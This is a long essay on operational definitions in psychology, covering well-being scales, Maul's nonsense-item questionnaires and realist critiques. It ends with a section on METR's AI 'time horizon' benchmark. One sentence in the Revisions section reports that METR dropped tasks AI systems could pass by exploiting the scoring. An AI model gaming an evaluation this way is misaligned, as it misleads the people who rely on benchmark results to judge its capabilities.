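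Her position also avoids an objection that Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, raised against another psychologist's proposal. They argued that nobody can reduce psychology's hypothetical concepts to operations, partly because it is unclear which operations to include. Vessonen defines a narrower concept of well-being alongside the broad one instead of trying to reduce the broad one. She gives both the same name, so she has to explain why the narrower one deserves it.

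### Carnap's criteria for a better concept

Her explanation comes from conceptual engineering, a philosophical approach that treats concepts as things people can design and improve for a task. It draws heavily on Carnap's 1950 account of explication, a method in which a scientist replaces a vague concept with a better one. One of his examples was "fish". People once used the word for animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could find many more general truths about the remaining animals, not because they had discovered that the old concept was false.

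Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria:

- exactness: precise rules govern its use and connect it with other scientific concepts
- similarity to prior use: it stays close enough to the old concept that the scientist hasn't changed the subject
- fruitfulness: it helps scientists to formulate many generalisations
- simplicity: it is no more complicated than it needs to be

The criteria can conflict. In the case of whales, zoologists gave up some similarity for fruitfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes fruitfulness as a matter of degree and simplicity as the last criterion, used to choose between candidates that satisfy the others.

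A definition by test does well on precision and simplicity almost automatically. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people how far they agree with five statements about their lives and adds up the answers, so two researchers with the same answer sheet will get the same total. But a questionnaire about shoe sizes could be just as precise and simple, so choosing a good test depends mostly on similarity and fruitfulness.

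Scientists need evidence to judge whether a concept is fruitful, because they can't tell by reflection alone whether it will support generalisations. But the evidence often leaves them a choice. Suppose they believe that a set of symptoms is a disease only if one biological mechanism causes them all, and after decades of research they find no such mechanism behind depression. They could stop calling depression a disease, drop the requirement of a single mechanism, or narrow depression to fewer symptoms and look for a mechanism behind those. Vessonen argues that the findings don't settle which option to take, so scientists have to weigh the drawbacks of each. She uses this account of concept formation to answer four common objections to operationism.

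### Too many concepts

Hempel worried that defining concepts by their tests would produce an endless stock of concepts. Vessonen replies that scientists will keep a test-based concept only if it proves useful, and will replace it when they find a better one. Psychologists, for example, already delete weak questions from a questionnaire and retest the revised version.

This explains how one test improves, but not why there should be fewer tests. A researcher who finds an existing scale slightly unsuitable has a good reason to write another, and each new scale may be useful to somebody. *Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) describes a trend in psychology away from broad constructs and towards specific notions and effects, and recommends an alternative.

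The more serious problem is that results from different tests are hard to compare. If well-being rises with income on one test but not on another, a reader wants to know which to believe. Vessonen suggests two ways to reduce this problem. Researchers can ask people whether the questions fit the concept, as Tennant and colleagues did in 2006 when they asked focus groups whether a questionnaire called the Affectometer 2 was about mental health and well-being. This should prevent the worst mismatches. Researchers can also link scores on different tests statistically. For example, psychiatrists often treat a score of 7 or less on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale as a sign that a patient's depression has remitted. In 2004 Zimmerman and colleagues gave patients both the Hamilton and Montgomery–Åsberg scales and used regression to find which Montgomery–Åsberg score corresponded to a Hamilton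 score of 7.

Such a conversion is useful, but it depends on the patients and treatments staying much the same. The Hamilton scale gives more weight to bodily symptoms than the Montgomery–Åsberg scale does. If a new drug relieved headaches and stomach trouble without improving mood, it would lower Hamilton scores more, and the old conversion would no longer hold. To see why, a researcher has to consider the patients' condition as well as their scores. Vessonen shows that operationists can manage many concepts, though they rely partly on knowledge that their definitions leave out.

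### Whether anything lies behind the scores

Critics also accuse operationists of antirealism, which here means denying that attributes such as depression exist apart from the tests, or that anyone could find out about them. If depression is only a pattern of test answers, research on its causes looks pointless.

Vessonen answers with an imaginary psychologist in the early twentieth century who has put together memory tasks, vocabulary questions and mathematical puzzles. She doesn't know whether success depends on one mental skill, several skills, schooling or practice at taking tests. When people ask what she is measuring, she says that for now she defines intelligence as what the test tests. She accepts that something produces the scores, but she doesn't know enough to describe it. Later she may find that scores are stable over the years and that some tasks correlate strongly, and these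 findings may eventually justify a concept of intelligence that doesn't mention the test.

This answers the charge, because someone can define a concept by a test while believing that the world contains more than the test. It also fits Boring's "until", which made his definition provisional.

But if caution is the reason for the definition, it is odd to keep the word "intelligence". The psychologist could be more cautious by calling the result a score on Test 4 and admitting that she doesn't know what produces it. Vessonen would say that the word is appropriate because the test involves problem-solving, which people already associate with intelligence, and because the psychologist thinks a revised test may one day capture intelligence itself. Both are reasons to think the test is a promising indicator, and Feest could accept them, so the two views are closer here than their definitions suggest.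 They still differ on what the psychologist may say in the meantime. On Vessonen's view, "she is more intelligent than he is" follows from the scores, whereas on Feest's it goes beyond them and could be false even if they are correct.

A provisional definition can stay in use for a long time. Vessonen acknowledges that moving to a concept independent of the test takes decades, and that after a century of research the evidence on IQ still fits several accounts of what intelligence is. She takes this as a reason to have a respectable operationist position to fall back on.

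### Whether researchers can define a concept as they please

Maul and Joshua McGrane argued in 2017 that once reality no longer constrains measurement, "anything does go". A researcher who wants well-being to rise with income could keep rewriting her questionnaire until the scores rise with income, then report this as a discovery.

Vessonen replies that colleagues will reject a concept that does badly by Carnap's criteria, and that public criticism will stop researchers from adopting whatever criteria suit them. She also argues that reality constrains the results even if the definition doesn't mention it. For example, a researcher who chooses two questionnaires can't choose whether people who score high on one will score high on the other.

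This is enough to exclude the shoe-size questionnaire, but it works less well against a definition that is only slightly biased. Suppose the researcher adds three questions about whether people are pleased with their home, car and holidays. Scores will now follow income more closely, so the concept supports a stronger generalisation, and a focus group may well agree that a pleasant home is part of well-being. The revised concept does better on fruitfulness and no worse on similarity. Her colleagues could rightly object that she has put income's effects into the definition, but they would be relying on a view about what well-being is. Vessonen can welcome that kind of argument, since she never claimed that the criteria could be applied without judgement. She is right that they rule out some definitions, but how many they rule out depends on how alert the critics are.

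### Error without a true value

The last objection, which Gillies made about thermometers, is that no instrument can be more accurate than another if each defines its own quantity.

Vessonen concedes most of this. Strictly speaking, an operationist can't assess the accuracy of her own test, though she can assess its precision, meaning how consistent its results are when repeated in similar conditions. To assess accuracy, she can propose a concept that doesn't depend on the test. For example, she might suggest that her questionnaire tracks people's overall judgement of how their lives are going, then ask them to think aloud as they fill it in and see whether they make such a judgement.

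*Respectful Operationalism, Realism, and Models of Measurement Error in Psychometrics* (Jané, 2024), a graduate student's attempt to work out his own view, shows what the concession amounts to. Suppose a man takes a well-being questionnaire three times in a week and scores 21, 24 and 27. If each score defines his well-being, he has three true scores and the questionnaire is perfectly reliable by definition, so calling it reliable is uninformative. A less strict operationist defines his true score as the average of all the scores he might get. If that average is 24, his three results contain errors of −3, 0 and +3. This operationist can talk about error, but her definition requires the errors to average out to zero.

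Now suppose the man likes to seem cheerful and always overstates his well-being by 5 points. A realist can say that his true score is 19 and that the questionnaire is biased. For the operationist, his true score is still 24, because a bias that affects every repetition doesn't count as an error. This is a serious problem in psychology, where people often have reasons to give flattering answers. Vessonen's think-aloud study might reveal the exaggeration, but only after the researcher has stopped defining well-being by the questionnaire.

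### What "respectful" operationalism respects

In another 2021 paper, Vessonen called a version of her view "respectful operationalism". According to Jané, who quotes her definition, researchers may define a concept by a test if they have checked that the test is usable and that it incorporates "common connotations of the target concept". The test must therefore respect what people already mean by the word. Jané's example of a test that fails this condition is a depression test that asks "What is your age?" It would give very consistent scores, and a strict operationist would have no grounds for rejecting it.

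The requirement largely repeats Carnap's similarity criterion, and it makes up for much of what is lost by defining a concept by its test. If the questions cover what people ordinarily mean by depression, readers can learn something about what interests them from a claim about scores. Researchers can also check whether the questions fit the word's ordinary meaning by asking people, which is easier than checking whether a test measures some hidden state, because that requires a theory of the state.

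People can be wrong about what belongs together, though. Most people once thought whales belonged with fish. A test that included every common connotation of depression might combine two conditions with different causes, and asking more people would not reveal this.

In *Modern operationalism in unification perspective*, Medintsev agrees that Vessonen has removed many of the points that critics used to attack, but thinks she did it by impoverishing the original idea. The early operationists wanted shared definitions that would end psychologists' disagreements, whereas the researcher in Vessonen's account admits that she doesn't know what her test tracks and that her concept is one of many with the same name. Medintsev is right that little remains of the early ambition, but this is a weak criticism because that ambition failed.

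### The realist reply

Vessonen's survey of the wider dispute, *Operationalism and realism in psychometrics* (2019), describes realists as people who think a psychological measure indicates a quality that exists independently of it. One of the best known is Denny Borsboom, a psychometrician at the University of Amsterdam. In 2004 he and two colleagues proposed that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On this account, asking people whether the questions seem suitable can't establish validity, because their opinions don't show what causes the answers.

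*The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) lists operationist thinking among the reasons why psychologists make so little use of psychometrics, the mathematical study of psychological tests. A psychometric model states how an attribute affects the answers to a test, so if the attribute is the answers, there is nothing to model. These models have practical uses, such as identifying unfair questions. Suppose a vocabulary question in an intelligence test uses a word that is common in one region and rare in another. People from the second region will get it wrong more often than equally intelligent people from the first. That is a reason to remove the question, but stating it requires comparing people who are equal in something other than their total score.

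The psychologist Joel Michell objects to a different step. He argues that whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychologists have avoided it since Stevens popularised operationism among them. He concludes that they should investigate it. In her thesis, Vessonen agrees that the usual methods don't show that tests measure quantities, but she concludes that a test can be worth having anyway, for instance if it predicts which patients will relapse.

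Realists have a difficulty too, as Jané points out. Before a realist can say that the cheerful man's true score is 19, somebody has to show that well-being is a real attribute with a value for each person, and then find out how the scores relate to that value. Nobody has done either for most psychological attributes. A realist who just assumes that errors average out to zero is relying on the same equation as the relaxed operationist, with less justification. But her assumption could at least be shown to be false.

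### Two tests of well-being and one question about income

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton compared Americans' incomes with two measures of well-being from a large Gallup survey. People evaluated their lives by placing themselves on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). They reported their emotions by answering yes or no to whether they had felt such things as enjoyment or sadness for much of the previous day. According to *The Money Buffer Effect in China*, emotional well-being rose with income, but not beyond $75,000 a year. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* notes that life evaluations continued to improve above that level.

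People who earn $160,000 have higher well-being than people who earn $80,000 if a psychologist measures it with the ladder, but not if she measures it with the questions about yesterday.

If she follows Vessonen, she will say the results don't contradict each other, because the tests define two concepts. She should report both results, name the test used for each, and choose between the tests by purpose. Someone studying how people get through the day will want the questions about yesterday, and someone studying why people change careers may prefer the ladder.

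If she follows Feest, she will treat both as provisional indicators and ask why they gave different results. *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being* points out that researchers usually ask about emotions over a set period but don't set a period for life satisfaction, so recent changes in income might affect the two differently. The psychologist could ask both questions about the same month. If the results then agreed, the earlier difference would have come from the wording.

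Under Borsboom's approach, she would ask what in a person causes each answer. Perhaps a considered judgement produces the ladder rating and a mood produces the other answer, so "well-being" names two attributes. Or perhaps one test misses real differences. Michell would add that she can't say two increases in income bring equal gains in well-being until she has shown that the steps on the ladder are equal.

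Later research supports separating life evaluations from daily emotions, as Vessonen's approach would, but it also found a fault in one of the tests. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported no plateau among people who rated their feelings on a graded scale when their phones prompted them, although they had chosen to take part and may not have been typical. He and Kahneman then worked with Barbara Mellers to find out why their results differed. They reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. The yes-or-no questions had hidden this because fairly happy people and delighted people would both say yes. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, similarly suggests that earlier weak results for emotions may partly reflect the limits of the measures. Using graded questions, it found that emotional well-being was higher in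 countries with higher national income per person.

A local operationalist could treat Killingsworth's graded scale as defining a third concept and leave the earlier findings as they were. She might prefer this scale because it is more fruitful and closer to what people mean by happiness. But to say that the yes-or-no questions had missed something, she would have to treat both tests as measures of how happy people were. Vessonen allows her to do this whenever the evidence is good enough. Kahneman and Killingsworth did so before they had the evidence, which is why they looked for it.

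## Green and other critics: when a temporary definition becomes permanent

Kahneman helped to find a fault in a measure he had relied on himself, but using an operational definition doesn't require a researcher to look for its faults. She can call her definition provisional, use it for thirty years and teach it to students without telling them she had doubts. Several critics think psychology as a whole did something like this. If they are right, the modern defence has a serious problem, because it assumes that researchers will go back and correct their initial definitions.

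The leading operationists knew that they ought to revise their definitions. In 1945 the journal *Psychological Review* asked contributors to a symposium how researchers could improve a test, such as an IQ test, if the test defines what it measures. According to Green, who tabulated the replies, Bridgman answered that an operation only starts a process of "spiral approximation". The philosopher Herbert Feigl called it the start of a "long labor of adjustment and redefinition", and thought that a concept should develop until researchers know at least two operational definitions of it. Both answers are close to Chang's epistemic iteration. The idea of a provisional definition was therefore available to psychologists by 1945, and the dispute is about whether they acted on it.

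### Green's concession and his textbooks

Green's 1992 paper attacks operationism, though people sometimes list him with its modern defenders. His only concession is in the second-to-last sentence, where he says that operational definitions might help in "piloting nascent thought" about a phenomenon but can't replace hard thinking about what the phenomenon is. He doesn't say how long this early stage lasts or how a researcher should leave it.

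Green thought that psychologists had kept using operational definitions after losing the justification for them. Many contributors to Sigmund Koch's multi-volume study of psychology, finished in 1959, had once strongly advocated operationism, but almost all of them, including Tolman, had come to doubt it. To see whether teaching had changed too, Green took about 20 textbooks on research design "more or less blindly" from the shelves of two university libraries. He found that 19 made operational definitions central to good scientific practice, and that 17 of those 19 paid little or no attention to the problems with them. Only one, from 1968, had anything like an adequate history and critique.

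Green says that this was not a rigorous survey. His list includes two of the textbooks twice, in different editions, and textbooks can lag behind what researchers do. But the most recent textbook dates from 1990, more than fifty years after Carnap saw that operations can't completely define a scientific term. Some of the advice also went further than a provisional definition requires. A 1983 textbook told researchers to continue with a question only if they could define its terms operationally. Researchers who followed that advice would drop a question because they lacked a procedure, when looking for one might be the most useful thing to do.

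Later authors found much the same teaching. Slife, Wright and Yanchar (2016), in *Using Operational Definitions in Research*, report that methods textbooks almost completely agree on how to produce an operational definition but, with a few exceptions, don't explain how to judge whether the chosen procedure matches the concept. Hibberd (2019), in *What is Scientific Definition?*, quotes textbooks published between 2000 and 2016, including the 2014 edition of a book by Hugh Coolican. Green had included the 1990 edition in his list and found Coolican less enthusiastic than the other textbook writers. The 2014 edition offers a definition of intelligence as "that which is measured by this particular intelligence test". This is nearly Boring's slogan, 91 years later, but the passage Hibberd quotes has no equivalent of his "until". Neither Hibberd nor Slife and colleagues give counts, so we can't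 tell whether the proportion has changed since 1992.

### Does the practice need a defence?

In a 1980 article, the psychologist Thomas Leahey called operationism a myth. He argued that operational definitions had depended on a sharp distinction between observation and theory, which philosophers and researchers on perception had since weakened, but psychologists kept repeating the phrase "operational definition". He compared them to a psychiatric patient in New York who constantly claps his hands to keep elephants away and, when his doctor tells him that there are no elephants in New York, takes this as proof that the clapping works.

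Howard Kendler replied that Leahey was obsessed with philosophy. Kendler wrote that operational definitions "need not be justified by philosophical analysis" and are valuable to researchers. Green sides with Leahey, arguing that any method commits its users to some view of what there is to find and what counts as finding it, and that if teachers leave this view unstated, students absorb it without examining it.

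Kendler has a point, because Wedgwood's customers could repeat a firing without any theory of meaning. But they could also see whether the pots came out the same. The man in New York has no comparable evidence, since there would be no elephants whether he clapped or not. A psychologist who says that operational definitions work should therefore be able to describe what failure would look like. This requires little philosophy, but it requires more than saying that the definitions help with research.

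Psychologists criticise each other's operational definitions and sometimes replace them. Green reports a 1986 argument by George Rosenwald that in social psychology this can go on indefinitely without settling anything. Suppose a researcher measures helpfulness by whether people pick up pens that her assistant drops. A critic objects that some people left the pens alone because they thought the pens were part of the experiment. She repeats the study, asking for donations to charity instead, and another critic objects that the donors only wanted to look generous. Rosenwald thought a critic could always point to something the procedure left out, because everyone knows far more about social life from living it than any procedure can capture. He wanted researchers to study how participants interpret the situation rather than try to eliminate their interpretations.

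In the history of thermometers, people also kept replacing one measure with another, but Regnault ran his instruments side by side, so he knew how much their readings differed at each temperature. The researcher who switches from pens to donations hasn't compared the two measures, so if her two experiments give different results, she can't tell which one misled her. She could find out more by using both measures on the same people and asking them afterwards what they thought was going on. Rosenwald also makes the task sound harder than it is, because a measure can rule out a particular rival explanation without capturing everything people mean by helpfulness.

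### Questionnaires about nothing

Critics in Rosenwald's cycle at least notice that something may be wrong. But three studies that Andrew Maul reported in 2017 suggest that a questionnaire may pass the standard checks even if it isn't about anything.

Maul started with a questionnaire by the psychologist Carol Dweck about whether people think intelligence can change. It has eight statements, such as "You can always substantially change how intelligent you are", and people mark how far they agree with each. Maul replaced intelligence with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine made up for a discussion of translation. He gave the altered questionnaire to 400 people and asked them to answer with their first reaction.

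Psychologists commonly report three checks on such a questionnaire. The first is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. The second is factor analysis, a search for a small number of underlying variables that could account for the correlations among the items. The third is whether the scores correlate with scores on other tests. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) gives Maul's figures for the gavagai questionnaire. Its alpha was 0.91, and two related factors accounted for 99 percent of the variation that its items shared. Its scores correlated at 0.41 with scores on the real questionnaire about intelligence, but at only 0.09 with two personality traits, agreeableness and openness, so each trait accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in scores.

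Only one word in these sentences was meaningless, so people could have answered according to whether they think things in general can change. Maul removed that possibility in two further studies. In one, the items were scrambled Latin placeholder text. In the other, each item was just a number, such as "1." The results looked even better. Alpha was 0.96 in both studies, and a single factor accounted for 92 percent of the shared variation with the Latin and 98 percent with the numbers.

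This threatens any defence that relies on later correction. Feest expects researchers to discover artifacts, and Vessonen expects them to delete weak questions and test the questionnaire again. Both need results that can show a definition is bad. If items without content pass the usual checks, a psychologist could keep a bad definition for decades while collecting encouraging results. According to the dissertation *Validity and Validation*, evidence for the quality of a survey usually consists of correlational statistics like these, and researchers rarely do extensive work to find out how people understand the questions.

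Vessonen treats Maul's result as a reason to define concepts by their tests. Her requirement that a definition stay close to ordinary use would exclude the gavagai questionnaire, because "gavagai" has no ordinary use, but it would not exclude one about a familiar word, even if people answered it just as mechanically.

### Why the nonsense scored so well

Borsboom's realist account of validity conflicts with operationism, but he too thought that Maul had proved less than he claimed. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, pointed out that the standard checks assume the test maker has written questions about some attribute, and were not designed to detect cases where this is false. The three researchers also doubted that Maul's questionnaire measured nothing. If each person decides that "gavagai" means some personality trait and answers accordingly, each person's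 answers will be consistent with one another, even if no two people have the same trait in mind. This consistency is easy to produce when the questions are nearly identical. They predicted that questions picked at random from different questionnaires would do much worse on the standard checks.

Arias et al. repeated the first study with 610 people, then asked them whether they had given "gavagai" any meaning. The table groups the participants by their answers, and its last column gives the correlation between their scores on the gavagai and intelligence questionnaires.

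| What "gavagai" meant to them | People | Alpha | Correlation with intelligence questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

About four in five people had supplied a meaning, and the questionnaire did poorly among those who hadn't. The evidence isn't perfect, because the question about meaning came after the items about intelligence, and some people may have thought of a meaning only when asked for one.

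It is harder to believe that people found meanings for whole lines of Latin. In a second study, 548 people rated how accurately seven invented adjectives, including "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a model with a single underlying variable fitted the answers almost perfectly, better than it fitted the same people's answers to a genuine extraversion scale. But a closer analysis found no scale running from low to high. The answers came from three kinds of people: some chose the middle option, some kept saying that the words didn't describe them, and some answered more or less at random. Together they produced correlations that seemed to come from one underlying variable. Answers to seven ordinary statements on unrelated subjects showed no common factor, which fits the prediction by Rhemtulla and colleagues.

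So the usual checks have some value despite Maul's results, because they can reject a set of unrelated questions. But they can't show that a questionnaire measures the attribute in its title, and Maul's critics agree with him about that. Rhemtulla and colleagues recommend comparing what people say about themselves with how they behave.

Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined*, objects that Maul concentrates on whether attributes exist and neglects what people want to use a questionnaire for. If a college wants only to predict which students will drop out, it can check the questionnaire's predictions against who does. This is a good reply for the college, but it doesn't help a psychologist who wants to say that the students who left had a particular belief about intelligence.

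### Whether a definition can be wrong

Bickhard, who accuses operationism of confusing meaning, measurement and testing, thinks better checks would not be enough. He asks in a footnote how a definition could fail. If "gavagai mindset" just means a score on Maul's questionnaire, no result can count against the definition. The claim that the scores measure some belief could turn out false, and so could a theory that predicts the scores. So a researcher who promises to correct her definition in response to evidence must be treating it as a claim of this kind.

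Bickhard uses string theory to show that a theory can have meaning even when no one can measure what it describes. He wrote in 2001 that physicists had worked on string theory for decades without deriving a testable consequence. Even if they were wasting their time, he argued, they understood what they were talking about.

Feest can accept most of this. She already regards an operational definition as a tentative claim that certain data indicate a phenomenon, and such a claim can be false. Vessonen would answer that a definition can also fail by being useless, as the old concept of fish did for zoologists. But a useless definition can be hard to recognise. Maul's gavagai scores were consistent and correlated with another test, and researchers often take both as signs that a measure is worth keeping.

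Hibberd does not consider operational definitions to be definitions at all. In her view, a scientific definition states the features that make something the kind of thing it is, as when chemists say that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen bound in a certain way, whereas an operational definition only describes what an investigator does. If we confuse the two, we lose the ability to explain. For example, if we define reasoning ability as performance on a reasoning test, we can't say that a woman did well on the test because she reasons well, since that would only repeat that she did well. Hibberd finds this mistake in a 2013 textbook, which teaches that a construct causes the very behaviour that serves as its operational definition.

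She doesn't object to researchers stating exactly how they tested for something or produced it. She calls this "procedurism" and thinks it is sometimes all psychologists mean by "operational definition". Some of the textbooks on Green's list may therefore have recommended a sensible practice under a confusing name. One textbook from 2000 says that an operational definition gives a construct its meaning, and just afterwards says that it specifies the researcher's activities. Students who learn both ideas at once are unlikely to notice when they switch between them.

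Hibberd's own standard for a definition is very demanding, because it requires features that every instance must have. She argues that a cluster of features that usually occur together is only a step towards a definition. Psychologists could not have met this standard when they began to study implicit memory, and they may never meet it if there are no sharp boundaries between kinds of memory. Hibberd does accept that essential features may emerge only at the end of a long research programme. Researchers need something to work with until then, and she seems willing to let them use a stated procedure as long as nobody calls it a definition. Bunge's "indicator hypothesis" would be a better name.

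### The defenders' best reply

Feest and Chang can answer that these critics have mostly found people who don't do what the two of them recommend. A textbook that tells students to choose a procedure, and never mentions revisiting it, is not evidence against researchers who do revisit theirs. Maul's own work is a good example of what Feest means by exploration, which is how researchers are supposed to discover that a measure has misled them. He changed the items one step at a time, from an invented word to Latin to bare numbers, and learned that consistent answers don't depend on content. Arias et al. then asked people what they had been thinking, and separated those who had supplied a meaning from those who hadn't.

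The reply is correct, but these experiments came long after Cronbach published his work on alpha in 1951, even though they needed only a few hundred volunteers and some Latin text. The reply also narrows the defence to definitions that researchers actually try to correct. Anyone can call a definition provisional, so we need some way to tell from outside whether people are using it that way.

### Four tests

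None of the authors discussed so far offers a list of tests for this. The following four are a synthesis of points that they make separately:

- Independent evidence: something besides the measure could show that it is wrong.
- Range: researchers keep their claims within the conditions in which they have tried the measure.
- Overlap: when researchers replace a measure, they compare the new one with the old one where both work.
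- Revision: findings have led researchers to change the definition, and they have said why.

The demand for independent evidence comes from Feest's account of artifacts and from Gillies's objection that nobody can check a measure that is correct by definition. Daniell met this demand when he used evidence from crucibles and fuel to argue against Wedgwood's clay. Maul's studies show that a correlation with a similar questionnaire isn't enough, since people may answer both in the same mechanical way.

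The range test is Chang's version of Bridgman's advice about extending concepts. Vessonen applies something like it when she asks researchers to include the name of the test in their claims. Slife and colleagues want researchers to report what they studied and how it differs from the concept they had in mind. Their example is a 2008 brain-imaging study called "The Neural Correlates of Hate". Semir Zeki and John Romaya scanned people's brains while they looked at photographs of someone they hated and of people they felt neutral about, and compared the activity. Zeki suggested that courts would probably use such results to assess the state of mind of murder suspects. But the study had only tested volunteers looking at photographs, and Sally Satel and Scott Lilienfeld objected that other emotions activate the same parts of the brain.

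Chang, too, requires overlap, and Pouillet met this requirement when he checked his thermocouple against an air thermometer. Boring similarly said at the 1945 symposium that researchers improve an operation by establishing that it is equivalent to something else. The researchers in Rosenwald's cycle constantly replace their measures without establishing such an equivalence.

They also show why a revision needs a stated reason. Someone who rewrites a well-being questionnaire until the scores rise with income has changed her definition, but no finding showed her that the old questions were wrong. Feest's history of implicit memory offers a model of justified revision, in which problems with priming tests led psychologists to separate intention from awareness. A new definition can't have such a history, so we can only ask whether its users have said what result would make them change it.

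Digit span is a good test case because psychologists in the 1960s took it as a measure of short-term memory as a whole. The patient K.F., who had a tiny span but learned normally, provided independent evidence against that interpretation. Many psychologists also extended the measure's range too far at first, assuming before anyone had checked that people reason with the store that digit span measures. When Baddeley and Hitch checked, they kept digit span as a measure of one part of working memory. The old and new accounts therefore share much in common, and a psychologist today can still use results from 1965 if she interprets them more narrowly. The reasons for the revision were also published.

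These researchers used digit span provisionally, even if they claimed too much for it at the start. But forty years after Baddeley and Hitch, Coolican's 2014 textbook, as Hibberd quotes it, still defines short-term memory as the longest list of digits that someone can recall perfectly in more than 80 percent of trials. This definition works well as an instruction about what to record in an experiment. But a student who takes it as an account of what short-term memory is will have learned the 1960s definition without the findings that led psychologists to give it up.

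## The AI time horizon: a capability defined by its evaluation

Psychologists needed years of experiments to find out what digit span measures. The best-known measure of AI capability, the "time horizon", dates only from March 2025, when it was proposed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed over their scores, and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

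METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that length seemed worth measuring because AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of actions, often had more trouble stringing steps together than completing single ones. In the technical paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues wrote that they "operationalize" the idea by finding the length of task that a system completes a given share of the time. We can therefore read this length, the time horizon, as a provisional definition of how capable a system is at software work, and METR has already revised the definition several times.

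### How METR calculates it

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

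METR timed skilled professionals on most of these tasks and used its researchers' estimates for 21 others. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful completion times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. On the tasks of a minute or more, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If slow workers were more likely to give up, the recorded times are too short.

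The AI system then attempts each task about eight times. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, and fits a curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, while h and β are numbers fitted separately for each system. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When a task's length t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means the system's success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

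A horizon of five hours refers to five hours of human labour, and the system may need much less time. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) corrects the common misreading that the system itself works for five hours.

### How much the success rate matters

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, uses the 50% figure as its example of what needs explaining.

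These two values are enough to work out β. If log is the natural logarithm, the formula is equivalent to:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, h is 289 minutes and t is 27 minutes, so 4 = (289/27)^β. Taking logarithms gives β = 1.386 / 2.371, or about 0.58. Each time the task gets twice as long, the odds of success fall by about a third. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

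| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | about 52 hours |

The 90% and 20% rows only extend the fitted curve, but they show how much the time horizon depends on the chosen success rate, which no fact about the system determines. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised might care about the 7-minute horizon at 90%, while someone who can easily check the work and discard failures might care about the 52-hour horizon at 20%.

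The choice of success rate can also change which system ranks higher. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the ratio is nearly eleven. A system with a 50% horizon of three hours and a ratio of five would have an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, so it would rank below Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon but above it on the 80% horizon. The choice affected the growth rate less in the original data, where the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

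The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considered a simpler model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task. Under that model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, so Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be 93 minutes rather than 27.

### Revisions

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR also changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or that a system could easily pass by exploiting the scoring. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, about 20 percent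 shorter than with the old suite.

In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the numbers in a fitted curve from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent but had less effect on those of earlier models. METR explained that results were becoming more sensitive to choices like regularization because the best models now passed most of the tasks.

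The suite could measure Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model from February 2026, only imprecisely. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To locate the point where a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails, and the suite had few of those left. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human completion times are more often guesses for long tasks than for short ones. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times.

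METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

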